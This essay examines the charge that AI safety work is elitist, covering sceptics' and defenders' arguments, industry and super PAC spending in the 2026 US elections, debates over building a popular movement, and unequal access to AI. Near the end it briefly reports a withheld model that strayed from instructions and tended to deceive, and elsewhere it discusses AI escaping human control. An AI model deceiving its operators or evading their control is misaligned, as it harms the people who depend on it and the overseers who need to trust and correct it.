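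Defenders also use arguments about motive. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) discounts sceptics whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI, and compares them to tobacco companies that denied the harm of smoking. This is a fair reason to distrust their reassurance, but anyone who accepts it must also let Lennard question the motives of executives who gain from warnings. The 2023 survey is inconsistent about motive. Its introduction promises to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", yet a later section dismisses attacks on AI safety researchers as attacks on character.

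The survey answers the accusation of greed by arguing that non-profit organisations would hardly choose such an obscure subject if they wanted to raise money. This argument was reasonable while the subject was obscure, but is much less so now that the heads of the largest AI companies talk about it.

### Three citations in one passage

The survey addresses the charge of elitism in a few sentences. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report that sceptics call the focus on futurism elitist and dismissive of society at large. They reply that nobody could say this without ignoring how much is at stake, the growing accessibility of AI, or its likely development into AGI. They cite one source for the charge and two in their answer, but none of the three easily fits the point it is cited for.

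They cite O'Neil for the charge, but O'Neil aimed the line about elitism at rich optimists. They cite Émile Torres for the stakes and accessibility. Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* attacked the psychologist Steven Pinker for playing down threats to humanity. In its second part, "accessibility" refers to powerful technologies that people can use for good or harm. Torres calls their spread an ominous trend and does not offer it as evidence that ordinary people benefit from AI or have a say in it.

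Torres is an odd choice in hindsight, having later become one of the field's fiercest critics and a co-author of the TESCREAL thesis. The posts under the username philosophytorres include both this defence of existential risk research and "Were the Great Tragedies of History 'Mere Ripples'?", which takes its title from Bostrom's notorious phrase. If arguments shouldn't be judged by their origin, this change of mind doesn't weaken the earlier argument.

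The survey's discussion of AGI cites a 2015 interview with the computer scientist Michael Littman, apparently as an example of someone who fails to look ahead. Littman thought raising awareness was fine but designing specific safeguards was futile while nobody understood what AGI would be. He compared it to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. His objection is to the usefulness of the work and doesn't depend on who does it.

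The survey's sentences are too short to make an argument, and they mix two replies that rest on different facts, one about who already has AI and the other about what AI will become.

### The access reply

Written out in full, the access reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary people increasingly use AI, or live with decisions that others make with it.
2. People are exposed to the dangers of a technology that they use or that others use on them.
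3. A danger to which ordinary people are exposed is not merely an elite concern.
4. So the dangers that AI risk work addresses are not merely an elite concern.

The critics would accept the first premise, since O'Neil's complaint is that software already affects the Starbucks worker and the defendant awaiting sentence. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Someone who uses a chatbot is exposed to its mistakes, but that is not evidence about the risk of extinction. A superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill people who had never touched a computer, so wide use is neither necessary nor sufficient for the danger to be universal. And if exposure is what makes a concern popular rather than elitist, the first concerns to qualify are unfair credit scores and unpredictable shifts, so in this form the reply supports the critics.

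Torres's sense of accessibility gives defenders a better argument. As powerful tools become cheaper and easier to get, more people can do great damage, and the victims of an engineered disease, for example, would come from every class. Yampolskiy regards deliberately malicious AI as the strongest case against sceptics. He argues that an engineer might prevent each kind of accident, but nothing would stop someone who set out to build a dangerous system. "Nothing" is too strong, because police and security teams can use the same tools, and he grants elsewhere that people can often defeat human adversaries. The argument still links wider access to catastrophe, but its strength depends on whether defences keep up.

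It also leads to an awkward remedy. If the danger is that too many people will have powerful AI, an obvious response is to leave the strongest systems in a few trusted hands, but critics who complain about authority already think that too few people control the technology. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy warn that draconian surveillance could backfire if people took it for a government attempt to gain control, but they favour "a healthy level of surveillance and checks". They don't say who would do the checking or who would oversee the people doing it.

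The access reply also doesn't answer the complaint about control, because it confuses being in danger with having control over the danger. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a bus driver, with all of humanity as passengers, driving hard towards a cliff and promising that the bus will run out of fuel first. Russell was mocking AI researchers who deny that their field could succeed, but his example also illustrates the difference between danger and control, since everyone on the bus is in danger and only the driver can steer.

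Littman dismisses the fear of runaway machines, but his reassurance has a similar gap. "We're the people, we're in charge here," he said in Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), adding that programs are not. A critic like O'Neil could agree that people are in charge and ask which people. A job applicant rejected by a personality test is not in charge of the test. Customers can exert some influence by no longer paying for a chatbot, but applicants and defendants usually can't choose the software that assesses them. If AI does reach everyone, the complaint about authority becomes more serious, because more people are subject to decisions they have no say in.

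### The trajectory reply

The argument about where AI is going needs more premises, and it is much stronger:

1. AI will probably keep improving until it reaches AGI and then superintelligence.
2. Such a system could kill everyone, or take control from everyone, unless people had learned to make it safe.
3. Learning how may take longer than building it, so the work has to start early.
4. Extinction would spare no class.
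5. So work on preventing it serves everyone, and anyone who judges this work only by today's AI has missed its purpose.

If the premises are true, the charge about interest fails, as it did for the astronomers who watch for asteroids.

Littman is a useful test because he did think about AGI and still wasn't worried. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, an interview from well before ChatGPT, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. Yet he put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction at "epsilon", or close to zero. He gave a human-level system only a 1% chance of improving itself to massive superhuman intelligence within five years, because he thought learning requires real-world experiments, which take time. In Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he still expected AGI eventually and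 saw little value in work on long-term risk.

Littman therefore accepted most of the first premise and rejected the second and third. He had extrapolated and reached a different answer, though the survey treats people like him as having failed to extrapolate. Readers of the interview gave him a better reply in the comments. One argued that a machine could be dangerous without a full human mind if it were very good at physics and engineering. That reply addresses his reasons, and neither side has to mention anyone's background.

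Another detail in the interview fits badly with the charge of elitism. Littman said that after every demonstration of a learning robot, the audience asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The public was raising a fear that Littman, a professor, found ridiculous. Still, he wanted people to learn enough to ask intelligent questions, and did not think scientists should simply assure everyone that all was well.

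On the third premise, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for AGI to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is on fire. They also quote an answer to the joke that fearing superintelligence is like fearing overpopulation on Mars: a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Littman's airbag objection was reasonable when there was nothing to test, but it is much weaker now that researchers can experiment on capable models. A safeguard that works on those models may still fail on their successors.

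O'Neil doubts the first premise. When the host of the SuperDataScience podcast asked her about AI that could do any remote worker's job as competently as an expert, she called it far beyond what she considered plausible. She likes to ask people whether they would go to a restaurant because an AI-generated review made it sound wonderful. Presumably her point is that the AI has never tasted anything. That is a good reason to distrust the review, but a weak reason to expect software to fail at law or programming, where clients and users can check the result. She does answer the trajectory reply in the right way, by disputing the forecast, and new evidence can prove her right or wrong.

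Some critics also consider the future. O'Neil ended her 2017 essay with a worst case in which "e-capitalism continues to run its course" with ever larger tools and no sceptical members of the elite. She expects corporate power to grow, while AI risk researchers expect machines to become more capable. The two forecasts are compatible, and each makes the other more alarming, since a company with no effective critics would be a poor guardian of a superintelligence.

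The fourth premise is true of extinction but little else. In a lesser catastrophe, such as a long failure of power and food supplies, money would buy a great deal of protection. The harms before a disaster would probably be unequal too, and Bender predicts that AI will hurt elites last. Alexander's phrase "rich and poor" therefore applies to only part of what AI risk work addresses. Even where everyone would die together, the critics can ask how to weigh that outcome against smaller harms that some people suffer now.

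Some defenders try to settle this by appealing to the size of the stakes. Yampolskiy writes that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", seems to count against scepticism. This is the most extreme form of the reasoning about powers of ten that O'Neil complains about. If the value at stake is infinite, a chance of one in ten and a chance of one in a trillion have the same infinite expected value, so the calculation can't be used to distinguish a serious danger from a fantasy. It would also justify rushing to build superintelligence if haste had any chance of saving the universe.

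Defenders do better to argue that the probability of extinction is substantial. Torres cites an informal Future of Humanity Institute survey in which experts' median estimate of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. That figure covers all causes, not only AI, and may be too high because people who think extinction is likely are more inclined to study it. But even a tenth of that figure would be alarming without any appeal to infinite stakes.

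### Whether the choice is either-or

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject the demand to deal with present harms first. They see a "false appearance of scarcity" in it, and write that AI safety is "in no way an either-or issue". In a footnote, they agree that society should certainly address the biased decisions O'Neil described. They argue that separating present problems from future ones would let the present ones continue and do more damage. They add that some technical problems matter for both current and future systems.

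This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the subjects are incompatible. Tools that reveal why a model made a decision could help a defendant challenge a risk score and help an engineer find a hidden goal. But critics who complain about priority are usually talking about budgets and attention, and there may not be enough of either for both kinds of work, even if they are compatible. A researcher can spend a year on only one project, and a legislature has a limited number of days.

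The survey also ranks AI risk above short-term issues, after denying that anyone must choose between them. In the same paragraph, it says that short-term issues "may not hold the same weight over time" and that a focus on AI risk "will dominate". Elsewhere it says that unsafe AI would take precedence over effects such as the loss of jobs. The critics therefore described the ranking correctly. Defenders would be more convincing if they acknowledged the ranking and argued that it is right than if they denied it.

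They can also point out that early research costs little. The survey argues that people lose little by starting early if the danger is easy to avert, and lose much by starting late if it is hard. That argument works for a modest research programme but less well for emergency powers or war, as Pinker showed with two false alarms. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction served to justify the invasion of 2003. In the first part of the critique, Torres replies that it matters how experts warn the public, not only whether they do. Torres is right, but thereby concedes that a warning can do harm even when the people giving it mean well.

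Alexander's Asilomar example also looks different to people who weren't invited. The survey cites a Guardian article by Jack Stilgoe and a co-author, who called for "messy, democratic discussions" about AI and thought the perspectives behind the conference's principles were too narrow. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy welcome the criticism and suggest that involving a wider audience could expose blind spots in the thinking about risk. Elsewhere they say that AI programmers have blind spots and that an inclusive approach would help. This comes close to granting the critics' argument from social position, even though the survey's purpose is to rebut critics.

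### Safe superintelligence as a cure for other problems

The boldest reply is that AI risk work would solve the problems it seems to neglect. Yampolskiy called safe superintelligence a "possible meta-solution to all the other existential threats". In his view, money for AI risk therefore helps indirectly with everything else. He also thought that AGI would probably arrive before the severe effects of climate change. The 2023 survey repeats the meta-solution claim and says that AGI could arrive early.

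Part of this is plausible. A machine that far exceeded human scientists could presumably speed up work on vaccines and clean energy, and Alexander's examples show that new technology can save poor people's lives on a vast scale. The claim about timing is weaker and conflicts with the survey's own source. Torres argued that climate change and species loss were already having catastrophic effects, some of them irreversible, so a later invention could not undo all of them.

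The argument also shifts from existential threats to "all of the other important problems". A wrongful arrest threatens one person's life and liberty, and the cause is rarely that nobody was clever enough to prevent it. Police departments could already check a facial match before they arrest someone, but often they lack the will, or nobody has the power to insist on it.

If "safe" means only that a system does what its operators intend, a safe system may still not benefit everyone. If the operator is a lender that profits by charging poor customers more, a perfectly obedient superintelligence will help it do so. O'Neil wrote about a futurist at the credit card company Capital One who said that her job was to focus on "positive futures" the company could make real. O'Neil doubted that this meant free credit for everyone. The promised benefits would reach the people waiting for them only if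 somebody made the owners share the system, and research on controlling AI does not do that.

Companies that want to build superintelligence quickly can also appeal to the promise that it will cure everything, because people it might have saved would die during each year of delay. That makes the promise an odd defence of a field in which many people want to slow or stop development. If governments banned superintelligence, extinction might become less likely, but the other problems would still need their own funding because there would be no superintelligence to solve them.

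O'Neil had already complained that the carefree believers think racism, sexism, classism and politics are "problems to be solved by technology". Her complaint also applies to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy when they promise that a safe superintelligence will take care of the rest.

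## The charge from the technology industry and from within AI safety

O'Neil complained that software judges people who never asked for it. Some investors and executives in the technology industry also call AI risk work elitist, but for nearly the opposite reason. They say that a small network of unelected donors and experts wants to keep a useful technology from ordinary people. Some people within AI safety make a milder complaint. They take the danger seriously but think their own field is too closed to do much about it.

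### The industry's version

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument in two essays in 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* compares AI regulation to Prohibition, which suited both "Baptists", who sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, and "bootleggers", who made money from the ban. His Baptists are people who believe AI could kill everyone, and his bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation shut out start-ups. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is closer to a charge of elitism. Its list of enemies includes credentialed experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable" and never suffer the consequences of their theories. According to Transformer, Andreessen has also dismissed publicity about AI risk as "propaganda" and blamed "unaccountable dark money" for it.

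David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the bootlegger half of this argument against Anthropic. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules written to suit itself. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

The argument is strongest for open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A student in Nairobi or a small firm in Ohio can use one without obeying an American company's rules, and the company cannot withdraw it later. Andreessen wanted these models to spread freely and compete with the large companies. If a law made every developer buy a licence, or made developers liable for what other people did with their models, a large company could hire lawyers, but a volunteer would probably give up.

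The same features worry people in AI safety. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it, and a skilled user can train away its safeguards. How much a law would take from ordinary people depends on which models it covers. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers of the most advanced models, so it poses little threat to the student, but she would lose a lot if governments banned the release of every capable open model.

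The word "unelected" is less convincing. Advocates can draft a bill and pay for advertisements, but elected legislators passed the state laws that Sacks dislikes.

The technology entrepreneur Messer (2026) makes a cruder version of the charge in *The death of humanity*, writing that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because the danger makes them important. In his account, they first predicted mass unemployment, then switched to extinction in late 2023 when the jobs did not disappear. This chronology is wrong, because Bostrom published a bestseller about superintelligence in 2014, and Crawford and Cegłowski were already attacking the fear of it in 2016. Messer's employment figures may count against predictions that AI would already have taken the jobs, but they have no bearing on whether a future system could escape human control. His rule about distrusting people with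 something to sell also applies to his own reassurance, since he co-founded a technology company.

### Political money on both sides

Both sides have spent heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is the industry's largest network of super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums for political advertising as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Other large donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna. OpenAI does not let the public download its strongest models, so it is hard to describe the network as a campaign for open models.

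The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's side. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money does not go towards elections. The condition may matter little, since a gift that pays for other work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

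NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compared the two networks after the November 2026 midterm elections, when two races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48, many in safe seats | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

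The side that Andreessen accuses of buying influence therefore seems to have outspent his own. Filings up to 20 October also support this. The CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* total about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future's accounts are hard to follow. The network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission for roughly the same period. Pledges and money raised by affiliates may explain some of the difference. By 14 October 2026 the committee had received nearly $76 million, given $47 million to other committees and kept $23.8 million, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat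 von 2028*. Stan puts the sum left after the election at just over $20 million, and the Russian-language *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026) puts it at $30 million.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog considers a breach of disclosure rules. According to the writer Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed, one affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors and presents its campaigns against stricter regulation as a broad public effort. One of the network's largest donors has complained about "unaccountable dark money", which is strange given how the network itself operates.

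People in AI safety reply that the companies are the real elite. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the underlying problem is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that an "incredibly small group" of AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that conceal their donors.

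But Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among them, so the reply also damages Public First. A defender could say that Anthropic is paying for rules that would bind Anthropic itself. Sacks could answer that Anthropic could still benefit if the rules hurt smaller rivals more. Deciding between them would require comparing what a particular law costs Anthropic with what it costs a start-up.

Both sides got less for their money than they hoped. In June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, who nicknamed her "Data Center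 Darline", beat her in a strongly Republican state.

Some of the advertising had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement for a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another for a Republican "MAGA warrior". A network can use slogans like these to win allies in Congress without seeking voters' views on AI.

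When voters had a direct say, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In a CNBC survey cited by UA.News, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted them to continue. These results count against the claim that a few unelected people are holding back what the public wants. But they don't refute Andreessen's argument for access to existing models, because people can like today's chatbots and still oppose more powerful ones.

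The spending will probably continue. Public First plans to make AI an issue in the 2028 elections, from the presidency down to state legislatures. In November the Democratic National Committee presented a rule requiring presidential candidates to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and nonprofits to join its debates. Libnanews notes that the rule does not stop those groups from advertising.

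### Complaints from inside AI safety

The April 2026 Transformer article that described the nearly all-white protest outside Anthropic's office blames the field's isolation on a deliberate choice. For years, researchers made their case to executives and policymakers in private, or in long posts on specialist websites, because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The article grants that they had a point, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But by avoiding publicity, they left the public debate to industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals.

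As a result, the field has few allies. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, and that the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

Transformer also cites a survey of 17 AI safety experts, whose main complaints about the field were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". The source, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, summarises loosely structured interviews and warns against treating it as a systematic survey. Nine participants raised theoretical arguments and eight raised insularity. The rest may have agreed, since the interviews did not all cover the same subjects. Participants were asked about big mistakes, so their answers were bound to be negative. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an overview of the same interviews, reports that participants reached no consensus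 and had widely differing concerns.

Participants also meant several things by "insular". Two thought the field had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, on the grounds that extinction was "infinitely more important" than racism, sexism or concentrated power. Others wanted more contact with universities, more respect for the social sciences, or less jargon. Going by this record, only two of the 17 clearly made O'Neil's complaint.

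The remarks about power are more damaging. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, condemned the hope of solving the problem through "elite shady back-room deals". Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, called the field too "structurally power-seeking". He listed its efforts to raise money, gain influence in companies and governments, and favour people who share its worries for jobs and grants. Ngo takes the danger seriously, but his complaint is close to Andreessen's.

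Five participants thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped to motivate all three. Daniel Filan of the research organisation METR asked people to imagine that the founders of the three biggest oil companies had all been very worried about climate change, in which case most people would suspect that something had gone wrong.

The complaint about theory has become outdated the fastest. A commenter on the Transformer article pointed out that Anthropic and independent groups have since demonstrated in real models some of the problems that early researchers could only predict.

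### The case for a coalition

McCoy wants AI safety to ally with people who are already angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. He argues that the industry will always have more money, so the field needs allies with power of their own. He calls their grievances symptoms of a disease, the concentration of power in a few companies. He would put the people AI has hurt most at the centre of the campaign, because he thinks they will fight hardest.

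The reader who defended the field's recent research also objected that this makes no sense for extinction, which would hurt everyone as much as possible. The objection misses McCoy's reason, which is that unemployed graduates are more likely than others to turn up and fight, not that they would suffer more from extinction.

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network and a former television producer, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners must take "side roads" to that subject. He wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, because researchers from San Francisco sound like foreigners there. Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, which trains people who make online videos to explain AI safety. He says he could explain the danger to his parents. Singh, who grew up in India, doubts that a field in which brown people have no voice could produce a solution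 that benefits him, because its members don't know how he feels.

Of the three, only Singh implies that the field may be serving the wrong people. McCoy and Sherman could persuade someone who still ranks extinction far above everything else, because they are offering political strength. The article does not address the problem of trust this creates. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots and children may feel used when she learns that the organisers consider her worry secondary.

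Some evidence supports their view of what motivates people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about existential risk will not build the civil society movement that AI safety needs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised test in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction scored lowest on a measure of willingness to act, at 14 out of 100.

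The same post contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town. The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes less effort than going to a march, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in support. And if the developer builds the data centre in another town, the petitioners have still won what they wanted, but the danger from superintelligence is unchanged.

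### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, admits that there is a wide gap between the field and the public, but thinks a popular movement would make things worse. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht starts, like McCoy, from the fact that most people who support AI regulation are not thinking about loss of control. A movement would have to recruit them through fears about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and Leicht expects those causes to take over the movement.

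He argues that members of a movement rally round a specific demand and feel betrayed if the leaders drop it, but useful demands in AI policy keep changing. He thinks a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for rules on any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling, so the leaders of an AI movement would have no evidence to show their members when they wanted to change course.

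Leicht also fears for the field's credibility. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. Opposition from the populist right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, helped to persuade 99 senators to vote it down. Leicht thinks the opposition worked because the anger was visibly genuine. Politicians take 5,000 activists as a sign of what many other people think, even if they don't need the activists' own votes. If the industry can show that donors recruited the 5,000, politicians will ignore them, and may ignore everyone else who feels the same way.

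Extreme voices are another danger. Radical groups can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart, but Leicht thinks that would be very hard because AI safety groups share funders. The Center for AI Safety, for example, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

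Leicht recommends separate groups with narrow causes instead of one movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. Workers and artists could have their own groups, and if one group made a mistake, the others would not share the blame.

McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics". He says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. Leicht's proposal partly meets this objection, because narrow groups are organised too. But a group of illustrators has little reason to insist on tests for loss of control when a bill is close to passing, so somebody else would have to. If Leicht is right about takeovers, a broad movement might abandon those tests as well. The question between McCoy and Leicht is which arrangement gives such provisions a better chance of becoming law.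 Researchers could study this by tracking the provisions through bills backed by a broad coalition and bills that specialists promoted alone.

Part of Leicht's warning has come true even without a movement. After Public First spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, opponents could call support for regulation artificial without a street protest to point to. Another reader of the Transformer article warned that spending in contested primaries was putting off potential allies.

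### What advocates have tried

In October 2025, a month after Leicht's essay, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck from the American right, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan also signed.

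Names like these make it hard to dismiss the fear as peculiar to San Francisco, but a prince and a technology millionaire do little to answer a charge of elitism. The condition about public support answers it better, because it would give people outside the field a veto, at least in principle. The statement also made the kind of demand that Leicht said the field lacked, one large enough to rally people and unlikely to change with each new model. But signing it required very little of the signatories, and legislators would still have to define superintelligence and find out who was building it.

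In February 2026 Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the institute's Berkeley offices. Sanders had already called for a moratorium on new data centres, and by September he was also repeating scientists' warnings about superintelligence, though this sequence doesn't prove that the meeting changed his mind. Transformer found it natural that he was the first senior politician to visit, since he has spent his career opposing unaccountable billionaires.

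The alliance has a drawback. One commenter argued that a left-wing movement will not persuade a right-wing administration, and that populist conservatives would respond to the same fears if they were expressed in conservative language. Bannon's part in defeating the moratorium on state laws supports that view.

PauseAI's American branch has tried to build a broad membership without losing its purpose. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* explains that the branch welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This is a sensible defence against the takeover that Leicht predicts, because members can disagree about why they want a pause as long as they all want one. The approach is harder to apply to other organisations, which have their own demands. The same article, from late 2025, found little cohesion between Hollywood writers on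 strike over AI, residents fighting a data centre and researchers who study the singularity. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, said the two movements struggle to agree on data centres' water use. Some insiders also dislike such alliances. One person who commented on the 17 interviews was put off when PauseAI courted opponents of AI art.

A year later the groups were still far apart. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Wennerberg (2026) describes asking, at a talk by the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx, why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres seemed so disconnected. The audience laughed. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere, but thinks their manner makes them hard to believe. One of them had just published a long, carefully qualified post that put the chance of AI wrecking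 normal life within a year at perhaps 20%, with death and enslavement among the possible reasons. Most people who believed that would be frantic. But policymakers expect experts to sound calm, so a tone that convinced the protesters might damage the credibility that Leicht wants the field to protect.

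## Who has access to AI and whom its failures reach

Both replies to the charge of elitism rest on facts that outsiders can check. The access reply holds only if AI has reached ordinary people, and the trajectory reply holds only if AI keeps getting more capable. But "reached" is vague, because one person may use a chatbot every day and gain little from it, another may lose a job to software she has never seen, and neither has a say in what AI companies build next.

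### Who uses AI

In its September 2026 recap of its developer conference, DevDay, OpenAI said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, or about one person in seven. The figure was 100 million in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google and Meta each claim a billion or more users for their assistants, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that they count monthly users, which gives a larger number than a weekly count would. Many people also use more than one assistant, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

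In 2024, men, younger people, graduates and white-collar workers were more likely than others to use generative AI at work, the Harvard Gazette (2024) reported. Young and educated people usually adopt a new technology first. Men's higher use was less typical, since in the 1980s women used personal computers at work more than men did.

That lead has since disappeared, at least for ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, and one was a Harvard economist. Search Engine Land reports their finding that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Names are a rough guide to sex, but the method's errors would have to change a great deal in eighteen months to produce a shift that large.

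The study also found that use was growing four times as fast in low-income countries as in high-income ones, but the gap between them can still widen at those rates. For example, if the number of users per hundred people rises from 2 to 10 in a poor country and from 30 to 60 in a rich one, growth is four times as fast in the poor country, yet the gap increases from 28 users to 50.

Anthropic found in its third Economic Index report that a country's use of Claude was strongly correlated with its income. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) lists Israel, Singapore and Canada among the countries with high use per head, and India and Nigeria among those that lag. India accounts for 5.8% of all use of Claude.ai, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. But it has more than a sixth of the world's people, so its use per head is only about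 a third of the world average.

It is less certain that income explains the pattern. *The Financial Times* reported Anthropic's data in January 2026 under a headline about rich countries deepening inequality. In response, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argued that the underlying research did not really support that conclusion, and questioned whether income per head explains the differences between countries. Claude is also a much smaller product than ChatGPT, and its customers may not resemble AI users in general.

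Roughly two billion people don't use the internet, so they can't use a chatbot however cheap it is. Others are online but get worse answers than English speakers do, because their language has little written text for a model to learn from. Mobile data also costs money, even when the chatbot is free. The access reply is right that AI has spread far beyond Silicon Valley, but "everyone" is an overstatement, because many of the world's poorest people still lack access.

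### What they can use

OpenAI has written that access to AI should be treated as a basic right. In August 2026 it gave free users a model named GPT-5.6 Luna with unlimited text chat, while subscribers got a stronger model, Sol. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* cites tests in which Sol made about 68% fewer factual errors than an older model, and Luna made 62% fewer. If the older model made 100 errors, Sol would make about 32 and Luna 38. OpenAI ran the tests itself and may not have used the same questions for both models, but the results suggest that a subscription buys only a modest gain in accuracy.

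A subscription buys much more when it includes agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering. OpenAI's agents, called "dots", monitor a user's email and calendar without waiting for a prompt and browse websites on their own computer. In December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan but didn't say whether free users would ever get them, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI has just over 100 million paying customers, and roughly eleven in twelve of its users don't pay. For someone who lives on three dollars a day, each month's subscription would cost almost a week's income.

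The gap between a subscriber and an OpenAI employee is larger still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. One day's use would pay for the $20 plan for ten years. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day. These are list prices, and running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less, but that much computing is far beyond what a member of the public could afford.

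Employees of AI companies may also have access to better models than the public. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI policy commentator Peter Wildeford says that companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. Companies sometimes withhold models for safety reasons. TVN24 reports that OpenAI dropped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model strayed too often from its instructions and tended to deceive.

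Companies also restrict access to particular abilities. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. OpenAI therefore released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave the full abilities to a small group of selected users. Anthropic also limited access to the strongest cyber abilities of Claude Mythos. These limits are meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers find them.

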